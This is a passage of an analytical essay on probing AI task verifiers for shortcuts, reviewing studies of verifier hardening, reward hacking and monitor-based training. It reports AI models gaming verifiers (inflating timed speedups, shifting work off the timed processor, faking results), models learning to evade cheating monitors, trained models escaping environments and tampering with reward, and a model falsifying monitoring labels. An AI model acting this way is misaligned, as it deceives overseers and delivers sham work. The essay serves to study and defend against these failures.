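The blind prober working without shared repairs reached the "robust" label in the second round. Its repairs had cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 76% to 20%, but Opus 4.7 succeeded as often as it did with the original verifier.

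Greater strength doesn't fully explain this, because Opus 4.7 succeeded less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro against the original verifier. A likely explanation is that the prober and Gemini 3.1 Pro belong to the same model family and tend to try the same things, while Opus 4.7 relied on shortcuts that the prober had not found. The paper doesn't test this explanation, and the result comes from one verifier. The result does show that an agent can find shortcuts a prober missed by searching in a different place, even if it doesn't search harder.

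Sharing repairs among tasks helped the blind prober almost as much as the source code did. In effect, each verifier benefited from attempts on up to 100 tasks instead of one, which made up for much of the missing information. On Terminal-Bench, however, shared repairs did not help against exploits that people had discovered and published. When Zhong and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro descriptions of these exploits, it succeeded in 42.9% of attempts before hardening by a blind prober with shared repairs, and 50.7% afterward. They suggest that the prober never tried attacks of this type, so the repairs left them open, and that the repairs added new machinery that the attacks could exploit.

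Information can also suggest ideas. Only verifier-aware probers found the KernelBench shortcut mentioned earlier, which is easier to notice with the speedup formula in view. The formula divides the reference program's time by the submission's time, so a submission can raise its speedup by slowing down the reference. One submission that did this earned a reported speedup of 93,862.

With verifier access and shared repairs, the loop also made 77 Terminal-Bench tasks harder to exploit, though far from safe. Gemini 3.1 Pro's blind attacks passed in 39% of attempts before hardening and 17% afterward. When the model had descriptions of the published exploits, its rate fell only from 50% to 39%. Zhong and colleagues conclude that their repairs work much better against shortcuts devised by agents than against those devised by people. That is the more useful protection for a client worried about an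 agent, provided the agent has not read about the shortcuts people devised.

### The same model with and without the verifier

In October, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* repeated the experiment with newer models and a stricter loop. Before any probing, the procedure moves the verifier into a separate container, which receives only listed files from the agent's workspace. The fixer can change both the list and the verifier. The prober always sees the verifier's source code. The loop runs for up to 15 rounds, again with three attempts per round.

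GPT-5.6 Luna hardened tasks from Terminal-Bench and SETA, and GPT-5.6 Terra hardened tasks from KernelBench. Three stronger models then attacked each task three times under each condition, and a judge model confirmed which passing attempts were shortcuts. Claude Opus 5 was usually the most successful attacker. The table gives its attack success rate as a share of attempts.

| Tasks | What Opus 5 could see | Original | Separate container | After hardening |
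|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench (53) | Task only | 93.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| KernelBench (53) | Task and verifier | 98.1% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| Terminal-Bench (102) | Task only | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench (102) | Task and verifier | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| SETA (155) | Task only | 90.1% | 62.8% | 35.1% |
| SETA (155) | Task and verifier | 98.9% | 95.1% | 74.2% |

The last column for KernelBench isolates the effect of information, because the model, tasks, verifiers and number of attempts were the same in both conditions. Opus 5 never beat the verifiers when blind, but beat them four times in five with the source code. A client who had used Opus 5 as a blind prober would therefore have found nothing, even though the same model could usually beat those verifiers with that access.

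Which of the two figures applies to a client depends on what the agent will see, and the client may be wrong about that. Many clients give a coding agent the tests so it can check its own work. An agent that can submit repeatedly also learns something about a hidden verifier from each rejection. The agents that broke into Hugging Face apparently did so largely to learn how a scorer worked.

The table also shows that little of the blind protection on KernelBench came from probing. The separate container and a timer running outside the submitted program had already reduced Opus 5's blind success rate from 93.1% to 3.1%, and the loop removed the last three points. Against an attacker who could read the verifier, the container helped very little on any of the three benchmarks, and most of the improvement came from the loop.

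A prober can also use access to the verifier's source code to help the client. On Terminal-Bench, Opus 5's verifier-aware success rate after hardening was 63.1% when the prober could read the source code and 91.2% when it could not. Its blind success rate was 12.1% and 25.8%, respectively. Letting a weak prober read the verifier therefore improved protection against a stronger attacker, whether or not the attacker could read it too. The prober should see everything unless the client has a particular reason to probe blind.

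Averages like these don't describe any single task well. After hardening, Opus 5's blind attacks succeeded in 12.1% of attempts on Terminal-Bench. If every attempt had the same chance of success on every task, at least one of three attempts would have succeeded on 32% of the tasks. The actual figure was 17.6%, and on those tasks about two attempts in three succeeded. A few specifications were still easy to exploit, while all three attempts failed on the rest. A client with one specification needs to know which group it belongs to, and repeating a probe helps more in detecting easily exploited specifications than in detecting shortcuts that Opus 5 rarely finds.

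The October study reports that Opus 5 could initially exploit 295 tasks blind across the three benchmarks, and that it failed on 201 of them (68.1%) after hardening. "Failed" again means three unsuccessful attempts, so Opus 5 would probably still find a shortcut in some of the 201 with a few more attempts.

### Two verifiers with the same label

One KernelBench task asks for a faster program to average a large array of numbers. The loop went through five shortcuts and five repairs. The prober first tampered with the saved reference results, then copied them, then altered the reference program. After repairs blocked these shortcuts, the prober computed the right answer when the verifier checked correctness but returned zeros, which took little computation, when the verifier measured speed. The fixer made the verifier also check the output of every timed call. Every timed call had the same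 input, so the prober computed one correct result and reused it. The fixer then supplied fresh inputs.

All three attempts in the next round failed, and the loop stopped with the label "robust". Opus 5 later found another shortcut, which was to move the computation from the graphics processor to the main processor and give the graphics processor only tiny jobs. The timer measured only the graphics processor, so the program appeared extremely fast. Opus 5 must have found this shortcut by reading the verifier, because none of its attacks without the source code succeeded on the hardened KernelBench tasks.

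This shortcut closely resembles the afternoon job, because in both the agent moves the slow work to where it isn't timed. Terra had the verifier's source code and had already explored two ways to falsify the timing, but it didn't get this one to work in its last three attempts.

A SETA task about repairing a program that starts and stops other processes ended better. Luna found four shortcuts, the fixer closed them, and three further attempts failed. Opus 5, which could see the verifier, had succeeded in all three attempts on the original task and all three after the move to a separate container, but it failed in all three after hardening. These failures are only weak evidence that this one verifier is sound, but the repairs clearly made a difference.

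In both cases, the loop's record shows several repairs, three failures and the label "robust". A client who saw only that record could not have known which verifier would withstand Opus 5.

### What hardening costs

The loop is cheap to run. The October study estimates that model use costs an average of $1.45 per task on Terminal-Bench, $1.65 on SETA and $4.42 on KernelBench, excluding preparation and some of the judging and reviewing. A low cost can be a sign of a weak probe. On Terminal-Bench, the loop cost only $0.54 per task when the prober had no access to the source code, probably because a blind prober finds less and the loop stops sooner.

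A client may lose more when the hardened verifier rejects honest work. In June, Zhong and colleagues saved time on KernelBench by using the reference solution in place of a solver. One of the resulting repairs blocked a standard function for submitting custom GPU code, even though the task's instructions use that function as their example. The reference solution never calls the function, so the loop did not detect the problem. The final verifier blocked every attack in the test, but it also rejected every honest solution from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7. The researchers then showed the fixer one of the rejected honest solutions and had it relax the checks responsible. After this, the verifier accepted 98% of Gemini's honest solutions and 92% of Opus's, and still blocked the attacks.

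Using a model as the solver reduces such losses but doesn't prevent them. On Terminal-Bench, where the June loop did use a model solver, the share of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest attempts that passed fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. In a task about debugging a statistical model, the fixer had added a check against the reference solution's intermediate calculations. This stopped agents from faking success, but it also rejected solutions that added a penalty term to the model, which is common practice.

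The October loop accepts a repair only if a reviewing model approves it, all the stored honest solutions still pass, and a solver with no hints can still do the task. In one case, all 11 stored solutions passed after a repair, but the solver's new honest solution failed because it needed a file that the fixer had removed from the list of transferred files. The fixer then restored the file.

With these checks, the share of Opus 5's honest attempts that passed on Terminal-Bench fell only from 93.1% to 91.2%, compared with a fall to 71.2% without them. On SETA, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 92.5% to 84.5% despite the checks. The October figures count every delivery that passed, so part of a decline could come from rejecting shortcuts that the original verifier had wrongly accepted. In June, the decline on Terminal-Bench was almost the same after a judge model had removed such cases.

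*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* acknowledges that the prober's ability and budget limit what the loop can find, that the hardened tasks still admit successful attacks, and that the label "robust" is "an empirical stopping outcome rather than a security guarantee". The checks on honest work cover only the solutions somebody tried. The results don't show how common weak verifiers are, because the 102 Terminal-Bench tasks are ones that Luna could both solve and exploit. They also don't show how well a weak prober does on tasks it can't solve, and clients often choose a stronger agent because the weaker one can't do the job.

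### Training as a search

An agent makes the most attempts during reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a verifier scores its runs and high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. Training builds on each success, unlike ordinary probing, where the attempts are separate.

A simplified version of the process shows how much this matters. Suppose that developers keep only the runs that pass and train the model to imitate them. Let x be the share of runs that use a shortcut, which always passes, and let s be the chance that an honest run passes. The share of shortcuts among the passing runs, and so in the next round, is:

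x′ = x / (x + (1−x)s)

Each round of training on passing runs multiplies the odds of a shortcut by 1/s, where s is the pass rate of honest runs. If one run in 1,000 uses the shortcut at the start and honest runs pass 20% of the time, 76% of runs use it after five rounds. If honest runs pass 80% of the time, only 0.3% do. This calculation assumes that the model copies the mixture of passing runs exactly and that the shortcut occurs at least once. The second assumption is easy to meet, since a shortcut with a one in 1,000 chance per run is almost certain to occur in 10,000 runs. A probe of 100 attempts would miss it 90% of the time.

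*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a shortcut that a model learned in this way. Gaia2 is a benchmark from Meta in which agents use a simulated smartphone with email, a calendar and other apps. Its verifier compares every action by the agent that changes something with the actions a correct solution requires. Exact rules check details such as the recipient of an email, and a judge model checks free text.

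In the tasks that ask the agent to look something up, the outcome depends heavily on how the judge assesses the message with the answer. When Froger and colleagues used the verifier to train an agent, it learned to fill this message with increasingly complicated code. The example they print contains no meaningful information, but the judge accepted it. They then added a check on the message's style, which stopped this behavior in later training runs.

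Froger and colleagues had good reasons to trust their verifier. On 450 runs that people had labeled by hand, 99% of the deliveries it accepted were correct. But these runs came from agents trying to do the tasks, so the figure may not hold for an agent that is rewarded in training for whatever the verifier accepts. The researchers also tested the verifier by altering correct solutions in ways that should or should not change its verdict. They note that such tests "only catch anticipated behaviors" and may not resemble what a real agent does. For example, people would have been unlikely to try a message full of code.

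Few clients train an agent on their own task. The retailer's agent will attempt the sales report once, perhaps a few times. But its developers have trained it on many other tasks with verifiers, and any habits that were rewarded there may carry over. The attempts that matter can then include those it made on other people's specifications.

### If the prober and the agent are alike

Zhong and colleagues argue that the difference between prober and agent matters less in practice than in their experiments. If both come from the same generation of models, with similar training data and abilities, they will tend to find the same shortcuts, so the prober is unlikely to miss one that the agent would find.

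A shortcut that neither the prober nor the agent would think of is still a flaw in the specification, but the agent won't use it. A client who wants to predict what one particular agent will do therefore wants a prober as similar to that agent as possible, and the best candidate is the same model. This is a good argument about residual risk, but finding out whether any shortcut exists calls for probers that differ as much as possible.

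Similarity between the prober and the agent doesn't by itself make the risk small. In the search-gap model, r = 1 when both have the same chance of finding a shortcut per attempt and make the same number of attempts, and the agent can still find a shortcut the prober missed up to 25% of the time. Rajan's repeated runs of one model showed the same effect, with each run missing tasks that another could exploit. To make the risk small, the prober needs to make many more attempts than the agent. If it makes 100 attempts to the agent's one, r is 0.01 and the chance is at most 0.4%.

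Requiring the prober and the agent to be from "the same generation" is also too loose a condition for the argument. The blind prober in the June experiment stopped most of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks but none of Opus 4.7's, although the researchers used all three models in the same study. The comparison involves only one verifier, but it suggests that a client should probe with the agent's own model rather than a model of the same generation from another company.

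Instructions also affect which solutions a model finds. A model that overlooks the afternoon job when the retailer asks for ways to cheat may well propose it when asked to make the nightly job faster.

The argument also stops applying when the client changes agents. The retailer might keep the specification for years but give the job to a newer model next year. Zhong and colleagues accept this and recommend updating the prober from time to time. The client then needs a new null result from the updated prober, even though the specification hasn't changed.

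### If the agent is not trying to cheat

The experiments above compare a prober with an attacker, both told to cheat. Most agents are told to do the work. A prober that spends all its effort looking for a shortcut should find one more often than an agent that might stumble on one while working, so the prober's failure would be conservative evidence that the agent won't find one either.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, measured how often agents take shortcuts without any such encouragement. The agents are told only to complete ordinary tasks with data, logs and code. The shortcuts are the kind that careless setups leave behind. In one task, the agent has to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a file in a neighboring folder that already contained the list and copied it in two steps.

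Across 13 models, the share of runs with a shortcut ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Automatic rules flagged the runs with shortcuts. In a manual check of 100 runs, three of the 50 flagged runs were false alarms, and none of the 50 unflagged runs contained a shortcut.

These rates support the objection. Suppose the agent is a tenth as likely as the prober to find a given shortcut in each attempt, and the agent makes one attempt while the prober makes 100. The search ratio is then 0.001, and the chance that the agent finds a shortcut the prober missed is at most 0.04%. The client can then rely quite heavily on a null result, even though it proves nothing about the specification.

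The argument is weaker when the honest work is difficult. Thaman also ran harder versions of the tasks, with more data, tighter limits and more hidden checks but the same shortcuts. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 steps instead of 12. The table shows four of the 13 models.

| Model | Runs with a shortcut, standard tasks | Runs with a shortcut, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
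| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The rate rose for all 13 models, which is very unlikely to be chance, although an increase as small as Claude Sonnet 4.5's could be on its own. Shortcuts also became much more common once a chain of tasks reached its fifth step, the first whose result the agent could not check. If no honest method can cut the retailer's job from three hours to ten minutes, every delivery that passes will be a shortcut, even if the agent has good intentions.

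How often an agent takes shortcuts also varies with its training. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a base model, but developers trained R1-Zero directly from that base by reinforcement learning. V3 took shortcuts in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%. Their later training also differed in other ways, so Thaman describes the link between reinforcement learning and shortcuts as an association. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, used a planted shortcut in 34.5% of runs under the ordinary prompt in the terminal tasks described earlier. The tasks differ, so the two figures don't show a trend, but a client who assumes that a current agent rarely takes shortcuts should have evidence about that agent.

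The argument fails outright when the agent doesn't regard the shortcut as cheating, because the prober's willingness to cheat is then no advantage. In that case q can be larger than p even when the agent and the prober are the same model. Among the runs with a shortcut where Thaman could read the model's reasoning, the model explicitly justified the shortcut in 72%, typically as efficient or practical. One model that had invented the results of a training run described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints".

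A client can probe for such shortcuts by having the model do the task several times under the ordinary instructions and having someone who knows the work read the results. For the sales report, one result might well be the afternoon job. The verifier would accept it, but a reader would only have to notice the start time to catch it.

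## When the probe becomes the target

The retailer closed the stored-report shortcut because the first prober found it, so the second prober had one fewer easy shortcut to find. A null result after a repair is therefore weaker evidence than a null result from a first probe, even if the prober is just as capable.

### Ten shortcuts, two probes

Suppose a specification allows ten shortcuts. Five are easy, and a probe finds each with probability 0.9. The other five are hard, and a probe finds each with probability 0.05. All the finds are independent. The client runs the probe, closes every shortcut the probe finds, and then runs an identical probe.

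The first probe finds 4.75 shortcuts on average. The chance that it finds none is 0.1⁵ × 0.95⁵, or about 1 in 130,000.

The second probe can find a shortcut only if the first one missed it. For an easy shortcut, the chance of a miss followed by a find is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. For a hard one, it is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The chance that the second probe finds nothing is therefore:

(1 − 0.09)⁵ × (1 − 0.0475)⁵ = 0.624 × 0.784 = 49%

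The table gives the average number of shortcuts left at each stage.

| Stage | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before probing | 5 | 5 |
| After the first probe and repair | 0.5 | 4.75 |
| After the second probe finds nothing | 0.05 | 4.74 |

After the null result, 4.8 shortcuts remain on average, and nearly all of them are hard. The client has learned almost nothing about the hard ones from that result.

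The probe's chance of finding at least one shortcut has fallen from 99.999% to 51%, although the probe is the same. A client who measured the detection probability d before the repair and used that figure afterward would be badly wrong. Continuing until a probe finds nothing, as a hacker-fixer loop does, helps only a little. In this example, that rule leaves about 4.4 shortcuts on average.

The repairs still helped, since the specification now allows about half as many shortcuts as before. An agent that searches the way the prober does would also have trouble finding the rest. But the null result does not show that the repairs are complete.

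This is how BenchJack's null results on WebArena and OSWorld arose. Its easy successes in the first round show that it was good at finding the flaws those benchmarks had then. Those successes support the later null results less than they seem to, because the repairs removed those same flaws.

Boris Beizer, who wrote textbooks on software testing, called this the pesticide paradox. *Boris Beizer on why test suites wear out* (textarcana, 2011) reproduces the passage from the 1990 edition of his *Software Testing Techniques*. Beizer writes that every method of finding bugs "leaves a residue of subtler bugs" that the method can't find. He adds that test suites wear out because programmers who get feedback on their bugs stop making the kinds they know about, and that better feedback makes this happen faster. He accepts that the software improves, but warns that a team without organized bug statistics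 can't tell how worn out its tests are. A client can keep similar statistics by recording how many shortcuts of each kind each probe found. If three probes found six, two and then no shortcuts, and all eight involved stored answers, the client has learned little about any other kind.

### Reusing the data that checked the last attempt

A related problem occurs in statistics with holdout data, the part of a data set that an analyst sets aside to check a finished model. The check is valid if the model doesn't depend on the holdout data, but analysts often revise the model after a check and then check it again on the same data, which makes the model depend on that data.

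In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show how large the resulting error can be. They generated 10,000 records for training and 10,000 for the holdout set. Each record had 10,000 random variables and a label chosen by coin flip, so no model could have a true accuracy above 50%. Their simulated analyst kept a variable only if its correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and exceeded a threshold in both. About 500 useless variables should pass this test by luck. A model built from 500 such variables appeared to be more than 63% accurate on the holdout set.

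The analyst used the holdout set to choose the variables and then reused it to grade the model. That reuse is a problem, even though checking each variable on separate data looks like good practice.

In the ten-shortcut example, every repair closed a shortcut. A repair that blocks only the exploit the probe tried is closer to the holdout experiment. Suppose the retailer had responded to the stored reports by rejecting any delivery that contains a file identical to an archived report. The prober's old exploit would fail, so the specification would look better on the probe, but a delivery that stored the same reports in another format would still pass.

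Rajan tested how far a client can trust a model's claim that a repair works. A model wrote new tests to block known shortcuts in eight tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and a judge model read the tests and decided whether they did. The judge rated seven of the eight tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. Of the 24 tests the judge endorsed, 14 rejected the correct fix. In later runs, a filter first removed tests that rejected the correct fix, and every remaining error that Rajan could confirm was a test that accepted both the correct fix and the shortcut. Eight tasks are too few for a reliable rate, but after a repair, the client should still run the old exploit and the reference solution through the new verifier, which should reject the exploit and accept the solution. Passing this check doesn't show that the verifier would reject a variant of the exploit.

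### One large repair or many small ones

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* compares the repeated loop with a single repair based on a fixed bank of attacks. To build the bank, the prober attacked each Terminal-Bench verifier, with no repairs in between, until it had 15 successful attacks or had made 45 attempts. The fixer then made one repair in response to all the successful attacks. The researchers tried this with and without validation, which checks that honest work still passes. The table gives Claude Opus 5's results as a share of attempts. All versions started from the verifiers in separate containers.

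| Hardening | Honest attempts that pass | Blind attacks that succeed | Verifier-aware attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate container only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| Fixed bank, validated | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% |
| Fixed bank, not validated | 83.0% | 18.6% | 72.5% |
| Loop, 2 rounds | 92.8% | 18.3% | 76.8% |
| Loop, 5 rounds | 91.8% | 13.1% | 72.9% |
| Loop, 15 rounds | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

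The full loop did better than either fixed-bank version. The unvalidated version came closer to it in stopping attacks but rejected far more honest work. The full loop also cost about six times as much as the fixed bank, and the researchers warn that the extra computation may explain some of the difference. The number of attacks alone can't explain it. After two rounds, when the loop had made at most six attacks per task and the bank could draw on up to 45, Opus 5 already succeeded less often against the loop's verifiers than against the validated fixed-bank ones.

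A task to fix a calculation in an astronomy library shows why. Both methods added new tests that the agent couldn't edit, but those tests relied on a comparison function that a submission could still alter. The bank held only attacks on the old verifier, so none of them exposed this weakness. The loop's prober found it by attacking the new tests, which led to another repair. Opus 5 later succeeded in all three verifier-aware attempts against the single repair and in none against the loop's version.

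The loop's gains also shrink, as the ten-shortcut example would suggest. Opus 5's verifier-aware success rate fell by about 10 points per round in the first two rounds and by less than 1 point per round in the last five. Its blind success rate barely moved after round five. The loop's prober was finding less and less, while Opus 5 with the source code could still beat the verifier in most attempts.

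Defenses that hold against a fixed set of attacks often fail once the attacker can adapt. With the verifiers in separate containers, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 3.9% of attempts when it worked from a list of published exploits and in 89.9% when it could read the verifier and devise its own exploits.

### Selecting for what the filter misses

So far the specification has adapted to the probe. An agent can also adapt to a probe or a similar check if someone uses it as a filter and then selects or trains the agent on whatever passes.

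In the simplified model of training from the previous section, honest runs pass with probability s. Now suppose a filter also catches a certain kind of shortcut with probability f, and the developers discard those runs before training on the rest. Each round multiplies the odds of that kind of shortcut, relative to honest work, by:

(1 − f) / s

A kind of shortcut becomes rarer only if f is greater than 1 − s, meaning that the filter catches a larger share of those shortcuts than the share of honest runs that fail.

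Suppose honest runs pass half the time. At the start, 1% of runs use an easy shortcut, which the filter catches 90% of the time, and 1% use a hard one, which it catches 5% of the time. Each round, the ratio of easy-shortcut runs to honest runs shrinks by a factor of 5, and the ratio of hard-shortcut runs to honest runs grows by a factor of 1.9. After five rounds, almost no runs use the easy shortcut and 20% use the hard one. The filter flags about 1% of all runs both at the start and after the fifth round, so a developer who watched only that figure would not notice that cheating had become ten times as common.

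A client can select in this way without training anything. Suppose the retailer runs its agent 20 times, discards any delivery that looks like cheating and keeps the fastest of the rest. If each delivery has a 1 in 20 chance of being the afternoon job, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 will be. The afternoon job takes only seconds at night, so when it appears, the retailer will probably keep it.

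### What developers have found in training

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes this problem in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Its training environments are tasks with verifiers attached, and it reports that those that allow cheating, or that nobody can solve without cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behavior. By spring 2026, it was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. It froze all changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments then in use for problems ranging from reward hacking to misconfiguration. Each flagged environment had to be fixed before it could be used again.

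The company says some flawed environments still get past its checks. Any cheating its models learn from those environments is therefore of a kind the checks are poor at finding.

To see what the screening might have prevented, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that it knew to be hackable. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows the harm that known flaws can do if nobody removes them, but Anthropic had caught all 80 environments, so the results don't cover the flaws that screening misses. Anthropic suspects that imperfections in its screening contributed to the incidents in which its models gained access to real computer systems, but it doesn't consider them the only cause.

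Anthropic later acknowledged that its audits before release had also given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behavior, including a security challenge that has no permitted solution. This is sensible, but it follows the pattern of the ten shortcuts, because the new tests check for what the last incidents revealed.

Penalizing a model for cheating that a monitor detects can lead it to obscure its reasoning rather than stop cheating. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) report in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that Baker and colleagues found this in 2025 with monitors that read the model's written reasoning. A 2026 study by Drori and colleagues suggests that the same can happen when the monitor sees only the model's output.

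Wong and colleagues investigated which monitors keep working when a model is trained against them. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on programming problems with a loophole that let it replace the tests that graded it. One monitor was a judge model, and another was a classifier that read the model's internal activity. The training procedure subtracted reward whenever the monitor detected cheating, and the researchers repeated each experiment ten times. With either monitor, the model still cheated at the end of most runs.

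The models learned to get past the monitors. When models were trained against the judge, the share of cheating answers that added an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed labeled test results rose from 5% to 21%. The judge was slightly more likely to miss cheating answers with these features. Models trained against the internal classifier first exploited the errors it already made and later shifted their internal activity so that the classifier detected less cheating.

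A monitor's accuracy before training did not predict how well it would work. The researchers simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy worked at least as well as real monitors of the same or higher accuracy. Random errors have no pattern that a model can learn. Under the 90% simulated monitor, cheating earned an expected reward of about 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25, and the model could not change this by making its cheating look different. A real monitor errs on particular kinds of answer, which the model can learn to produce.

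The same distinction applies to probes. Two probers can both have d = 0.9 before anyone adapts to them, even if one misses 10% of shortcuts at random and the other misses 10% because it never checks scheduling. An agent can learn that the second prober misses every scheduling shortcut, but the first prober's misses have no pattern to learn.

Some design changes reduced cheating. With no monitor, every run on the hard problems learned to cheat, compared with 60% of runs on an easier mix. This fits the formula above, because honest work passes more often on easier problems. Combining easier problems with a stronger judge and a lower threshold for flagging also greatly reduced cheating on two other tasks. Wong and colleagues conclude that better monitoring can't replace careful task design, though they studied only one small model.

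### "No shortcut found" as a cheap delivery

Probing is itself a task that the client delegates, usually to a model. The prober must deliver either a working shortcut or a report that it found none. The client can check a shortcut by running it, but can't tell from a report of none whether the prober searched for hours or didn't search at all. If the client accepts the report either way, writing it without searching is a shortcut in the probing task.

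Let w be the chance that the prober really searches, and d the chance that it finds an existing shortcut when it does. The client's actual detection probability is w × d. If d = 0.8 and the prober searches only half the time, the probe detects an existing shortcut 40% of the time. A null result lowers a 50% prior that a shortcut exists to 38%, compared with 17% if the prober always searched.

Evidence that models deliberately fail to report shortcuts when probing is mostly indirect. Trail of Bits found that Codex kept skipping files it had been told to read, and an incomplete search like that can end in an empty report. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, presents four case studies of models from several developers. In one, a model falsified labels meant for monitoring AI systems. Such a model could also falsely report that it found no shortcuts. The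 case studies don't show how often models falsify their work, and none of this evidence measures how thoroughly they search for shortcuts.

People also take shortcuts in such work. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings from its monitors as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Dismissing a warning avoided the repair work that confirming it would have required. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissal.

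A null result can also come from a scripting error that kept the intended search from taking place. Rajan found two such errors in his own earlier work, neither of which produced a warning. In one, the repair runs read the exploits from a file that a later experiment had overwritten, so 19 of the 20 exploits they targeted were not the verified ones. In the other, the script that retested the exploits skipped any part of a patch that it couldn't apply and ran the tests anyway. None of the 25 verified exploits would apply cleanly by the method it used, and an exploit that isn't fully applied can fail its test and make a repair look successful.

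*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* requires the prober to run an exploit a second time before reporting it. The prober may report that it found none only after "genuinely exhausting the attack surface", though nobody can verify that it has. A more useful safeguard is that the loop labels a task "robust" after three failed attempts only if it has already accepted at least one repair, so a prober that never finds anything can't produce the label. An accepted repair shows that the prober was able and willing to find some shortcut in the task, though it may have been one of the easy ones.

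Planted shortcuts test effort more directly. Suppose a client hides 20 specifications with planted shortcuts among the real ones. A prober with d = 0.8 that always searches will find about 16 of them. One that searches only half the time will find about 8, and one that always writes an empty report will find none. A broken script like the one Rajan describes would also show up as a low count. The planted specifications have to look like the rest, because a model that recognizes them could search those carefully and skip the others.

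The client can also ask for a record of every failed attempt and rerun a few of them. This makes a search harder to fake, but a minimum number of attempts is still another acceptance criterion that a prober can meet without doing the work, for example by submitting 50 trivial attempts that it expects to fail.

### Fresh probes that nobody has seen

If probes lose value through use, the client could keep one in reserve. The author would repair the specification using the other probes, without ever seeing the reserved one, which would run once at the end. Dwork and colleagues say that before their work, the only known safe way to use holdout data was likewise to collect a fresh set whenever a new analysis depended on earlier checks.

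A reserved probe solves the problem of repairs that only block a particular exploit, because the author can't fit a repair to an undisclosed attack. Keeping the probe secret from the agent's developers also prevents them from training the agent against it. If the prober has passed a test with planted shortcuts, the client has some reason to believe the prober searches properly.

A fresh probe isn't necessarily any better at finding the hard shortcuts. In the ten-shortcut example, the second probe was fresh in that it made its attempts independently of the first, but it still found nothing 49% of the time because it was good at the same things. A prober with the opposite strengths, which found each hard shortcut with probability 0.5 and each easy one with probability 0.05, would find nothing after the first repair only about 4% of the time.

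Such a prober may be hard to find. Wong and colleagues tested whether a model that had learned to evade one judge could also evade judges not used in its training. The training judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges from other companies fell by 34%, 33% and 30%. These estimates rest on three training runs and are imprecise, and stronger judges might have lost less accuracy. The result still suggests that keeping a check secret only partly protects it if it shares weaknesses with the checks already in use.

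A reserved probe is also easy to use up. If it finds a shortcut and the client describes it to the author, the author can repair the specification, but the probe's next null result is no longer independent evidence. If the client says only that the specification failed, the probe remains more useful, but the author doesn't know what to fix.

Dwork and colleagues offer a way to calculate how much a reserved check loses through disclosure. If k bits are enough to write down everything the author has learned from it, the author can have arrived at no more than 2ᵏ different versions of the specification. Suppose the probe would miss any given flawed version with probability at most 1 − d. The chance that the final version is flawed and still passes is then at most:

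2ᵏ × (1 − d)

With d = 0.99, three yes-or-no answers give a limit of 8%. Seven give 128%, which is no limit. A written description of an exploit takes hundreds of bits, so after one detailed report the formula gives no guarantee about the next null result, though the author may still make a good repair. The assumption d = 0.99 is also generous, since it has to hold for every flawed version, including those with only hard shortcuts.

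Their reusable holdout puts the same idea into practice. If a result agrees with the holdout data, the analyst learns only that it does; otherwise, the analyst gets a figure with noise added. The answers stop after a set number of disagreements. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) restricts the answers further, to yes or no. It describes scientists exploring one part of their data freely and using the holdout to confirm a result before publication. A client could divide its probers in the same way, with some finding shortcuts to repair and others kept for a final check. The mathematical guarantees don't carry over in full, because they rely on random samples from a known source, and no prober draws a random sample of all possible shortcuts.

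Using a new probe for every version also gives a flawed specification more chances to pass. Assume that the author's changes never remove the flaw, that each new probe would find it with probability 0.8, and that the client accepts the specification the first time a probe finds nothing. The client then has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of accepting the flawed specification within five rounds.

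## What assurance probing can provide

### A statement the retailer can defend

The retailer's second probe found nothing, and the manager who has to approve the handover asks what that means. "The specification has no shortcuts" claims more than anyone knows. A defensible statement gives the prober, its information, the number of attempts and the version:

On 3 October we told Model B to pass the verifier in version 2 of the specification without making the job faster. It could read the verifier's source code and the 30 visible sample days, but not the hidden days. It made 60 attempts in four hours, and none passed. An earlier probe of version 1 found one shortcut (stored reports), which version 2 closes. Model B also found 16 of 20 shortcuts that we planted in similar specifications. All 20 involved stored answers or tampering with the verifier.

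If the 60 attempts were independent, the model's success rate per attempt is probably below 4.9%. The results for the planted shortcuts suggest a detection probability of about 0.8 for two familiar kinds of shortcut. The last sentence may be the most useful, because a manager who knows the business can see from it that nobody tested whether the model notices scheduling problems.

The statement describes the conditions of one probe, and later events can make it irrelevant.

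| Later event | Why the null result no longer applies |
|---|---|
| A newer model takes over the job | It may find shortcuts that Model B missed |
| The retailer lets the agent retry until it passes | Model B no longer has a large margin in attempts |
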